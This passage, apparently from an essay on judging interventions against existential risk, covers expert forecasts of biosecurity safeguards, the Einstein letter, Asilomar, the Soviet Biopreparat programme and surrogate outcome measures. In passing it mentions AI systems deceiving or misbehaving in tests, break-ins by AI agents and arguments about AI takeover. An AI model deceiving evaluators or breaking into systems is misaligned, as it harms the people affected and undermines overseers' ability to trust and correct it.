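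These forecasts imply that the safeguards would remove 1.1 percentage points of yearly risk, which is most of the increase. But this figure comes from comparing two sets of answers from the same experts, not from a trial comparing people who received an intervention with people who didn't. If the experts all overlook the same side effect, such as would-be attackers switching to unprotected models, both the individual answers and the median will be wrong, and recruiting more experts won't help.

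Risk may also be lower in a world with a safeguard for reasons other than the safeguard itself. A government that makes DNA screening compulsory probably also takes better care of its laboratories. An expert who imagines that world may give it a low risk partly because of the better laboratories, and the drop from 1.5 to 0.4 per cent would then overstate what screening would achieve alone. To estimate the effect of screening, she has to imagine two worlds that are the same until one of them introduces it.

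If these experts overestimated the effect of the safeguards as much as the behavioural scientists in Bowen's data overestimated the effect of nudges, the true reduction would be about a third of their estimate, or 0.36 points, and the safeguards would still be well worth having. There is no particular reason to expect the same degree of error in such a different field. It would matter more if the safeguards actually raised the risk, but that seems unlikely, because screening blocks a specific step in making a weapon and has no obvious way of helping an attacker.

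Most of the experts in the study didn't expect AI systems to match the virologists until around 2030 or later, but testing during the study suggested that OpenAI's o3 model already did. Their estimates of how much a safeguard would help could also be out of date, or they could be sound because they depend more on biology than on AI. We can't tell which without an outcome to compare them with.

### Three attempts to control a dangerous technology

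In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that the physicist Leo Szilard had drafted. It warned that uranium might be used to make extremely powerful bombs and that Germany might be working on them. Szilard wanted the American government to secure supplies of uranium and support research, so that Hitler would not be the only one with the bomb.

The letter got Roosevelt's attention, and he set up a committee, which at first provided just $6,000. Research moved slowly until 1941, when a British report concluded that a bomb was practicable. Germany surrendered without having come close to building one. In July 1945, Szilard campaigned against dropping the bomb on Japan without first offering surrender terms, but the United States used two there in August. The Soviet Union tested its own in 1949, with the help of stolen American designs.

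Historians broadly agree that Einstein's 1939 letter to Roosevelt brought the possibility of an atomic bomb to the government's attention, and that the British MAUD report did more to start the full-scale project. They are less sure how much the letter hastened the bomb, since fission was already public knowledge and other scientists were also pressing for research. To judge the letter's effect on existential risk, they would also have to decide whether getting American nuclear weapons earlier made a later catastrophe more or less likely. After more than eighty years of scholarship, and with the archives open, historians understand the letter's effect on Roosevelt far better than its effect on existential risk.

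The biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 also worried that their own research could cause harm. They wanted to resume it while keeping organisms with recombinant DNA from escaping and causing disease. The US National Institutes of Health issued strict guidelines the following year and relaxed them over the next several years as experiments proved safer than many had feared. Biotechnology flourished, and nobody has traced an epidemic to this research.

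The organisers hoped for that outcome, but it doesn't show that the guidelines prevented a disaster, because the experiments may have been nearly harmless anyway. Many participants consider Asilomar a success because it won public trust and prevented clumsier laws. The historian Susan Wright criticises the scientists for defining the problem as one of laboratory safety, leaving out biological weapons, and keeping control of the rules. Wright and these participants agree about most of the events but disagree about what would have happened without the conference and which dangers it should have addressed.

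The exclusion of weapons looks worse given what the Soviet Union was doing. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. The Soviet government signed it and then greatly expanded its secret weapons programme, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked on the programme. In 1979 anthrax from a military plant in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat.

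The outcome was plainly very different from what was intended, but the treaty may not have caused the Soviet programme to expand. The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s, and leading scientists were urging the government to exploit new discoveries in genetics. Historians agree that the government knowingly broke the treaty and that the treaty had no inspections to detect violations. They disagree about how much the scientists' ambitions, the military's demands and a belief that the Americans were also cheating mattered. The treaty could have made a secret programme more attractive by leaving rivals without biological weapons, but the United States had already renounced its own in 1969. The treaty may also have discouraged other countries from starting programmes, though nobody can know how many.

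These cases are a poor guide to how often interventions backfire. They are famous because something dramatic followed, or because participants spent decades arguing about them. We remember the warnings that helped to inspire AI companies for the same reason. We rarely hear about the letters that presidents ignored or the safety rules that quietly worked. A better study would list every treaty or scientific warning of one type over several decades before looking at the results. Even then, historians would have to judge each one against a guess at what would have happened without it.

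### Measures that come before the final outcome

Nobody can observe extinction repeatedly, so the engineer will have to rely on outcomes she can observe sooner, such as whether a law passes, whether companies adopt a method or how often AI systems misbehave in tests. She can learn whose judgement to trust by comparing forecasts with these outcomes. DellaVigna and Pope used accuracy and other information to select the most promising fifth of their undergraduates and doctoral students, who then made forecasts 15 per cent more accurate than the experts'. The same approach might identify people who are good at predicting which methods companies will adopt.

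An intervention can improve an intermediate measure while doing harm that the measure doesn't capture. In the 1980s, many doctors gave heart-attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with more irregular beats were more likely to die. A trial then tested two of these drugs in about 1,500 patients whose irregular beats they had suppressed, randomly assigning each patient to stay on the drug or take a placebo. In the drug group, 63 patients died, compared with 26 in the placebo group, which was almost the same size.

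Test results could mislead the engineer in the same way if her method halved the rate of deception in tests but also sped up AI development, an effect called capability spillover. An intermediate measure can stand in for the final outcome only if it captures all the important ways the intervention affects that outcome. In medicine, researchers can check this by counting deaths. For existential risk, the engineer can measure several intermediate effects, including harmful ones such as new investment, but she still needs an argument about how to add them up.

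Smaller disasters, such as laboratory accidents, false alarms in nuclear warning systems and break-ins by AI agents, are more frequent, so governments can count them and find out whether a safeguard reduces them. Reducing them is also worthwhile whether or not it lowers the risk of extinction. But smaller disasters may have different causes from the largest ones. For example, better security could prevent nearly every accidental leak from a laboratory without stopping a government from releasing a pathogen on purpose.

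*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to examine such arguments. When uncertainty is low, people can support a safety claim by measuring the system directly. When uncertainty is very high, as with Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about superintelligence, they may have to rely on structural and theoretical arguments, which need support of their own. Under the proposed method, decision-makers list the simplifications in their reasoning, such as "fewer failures in tests mean a lower risk of takeover", and ask whether each is true enough for the decision at hand. Barrett and colleagues also designed tests of whether a decision-maker understands the argument, but they haven't yet tried them on anyone, so there is no evidence that the method leads to better choices.

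Practice at forecasting will probably improve the engineer's judgement most about the early steps, such as whether a law will pass, but improvement there is worth least. Suppose she is 80 per cent sure that a campaign will produce a law, and 55 per cent sure that the law would lower the risk by 5 millionths rather than raise it by 5. The campaign's expected reduction in risk is 0.8 × (0.55 × 5 − 0.45 × 5), or 0.4 millionths. If she became certain that the law would pass, this would rise only to 0.5, but if she instead had good reason to be 65 per cent sure that the law would help, it would rise to 1.2.
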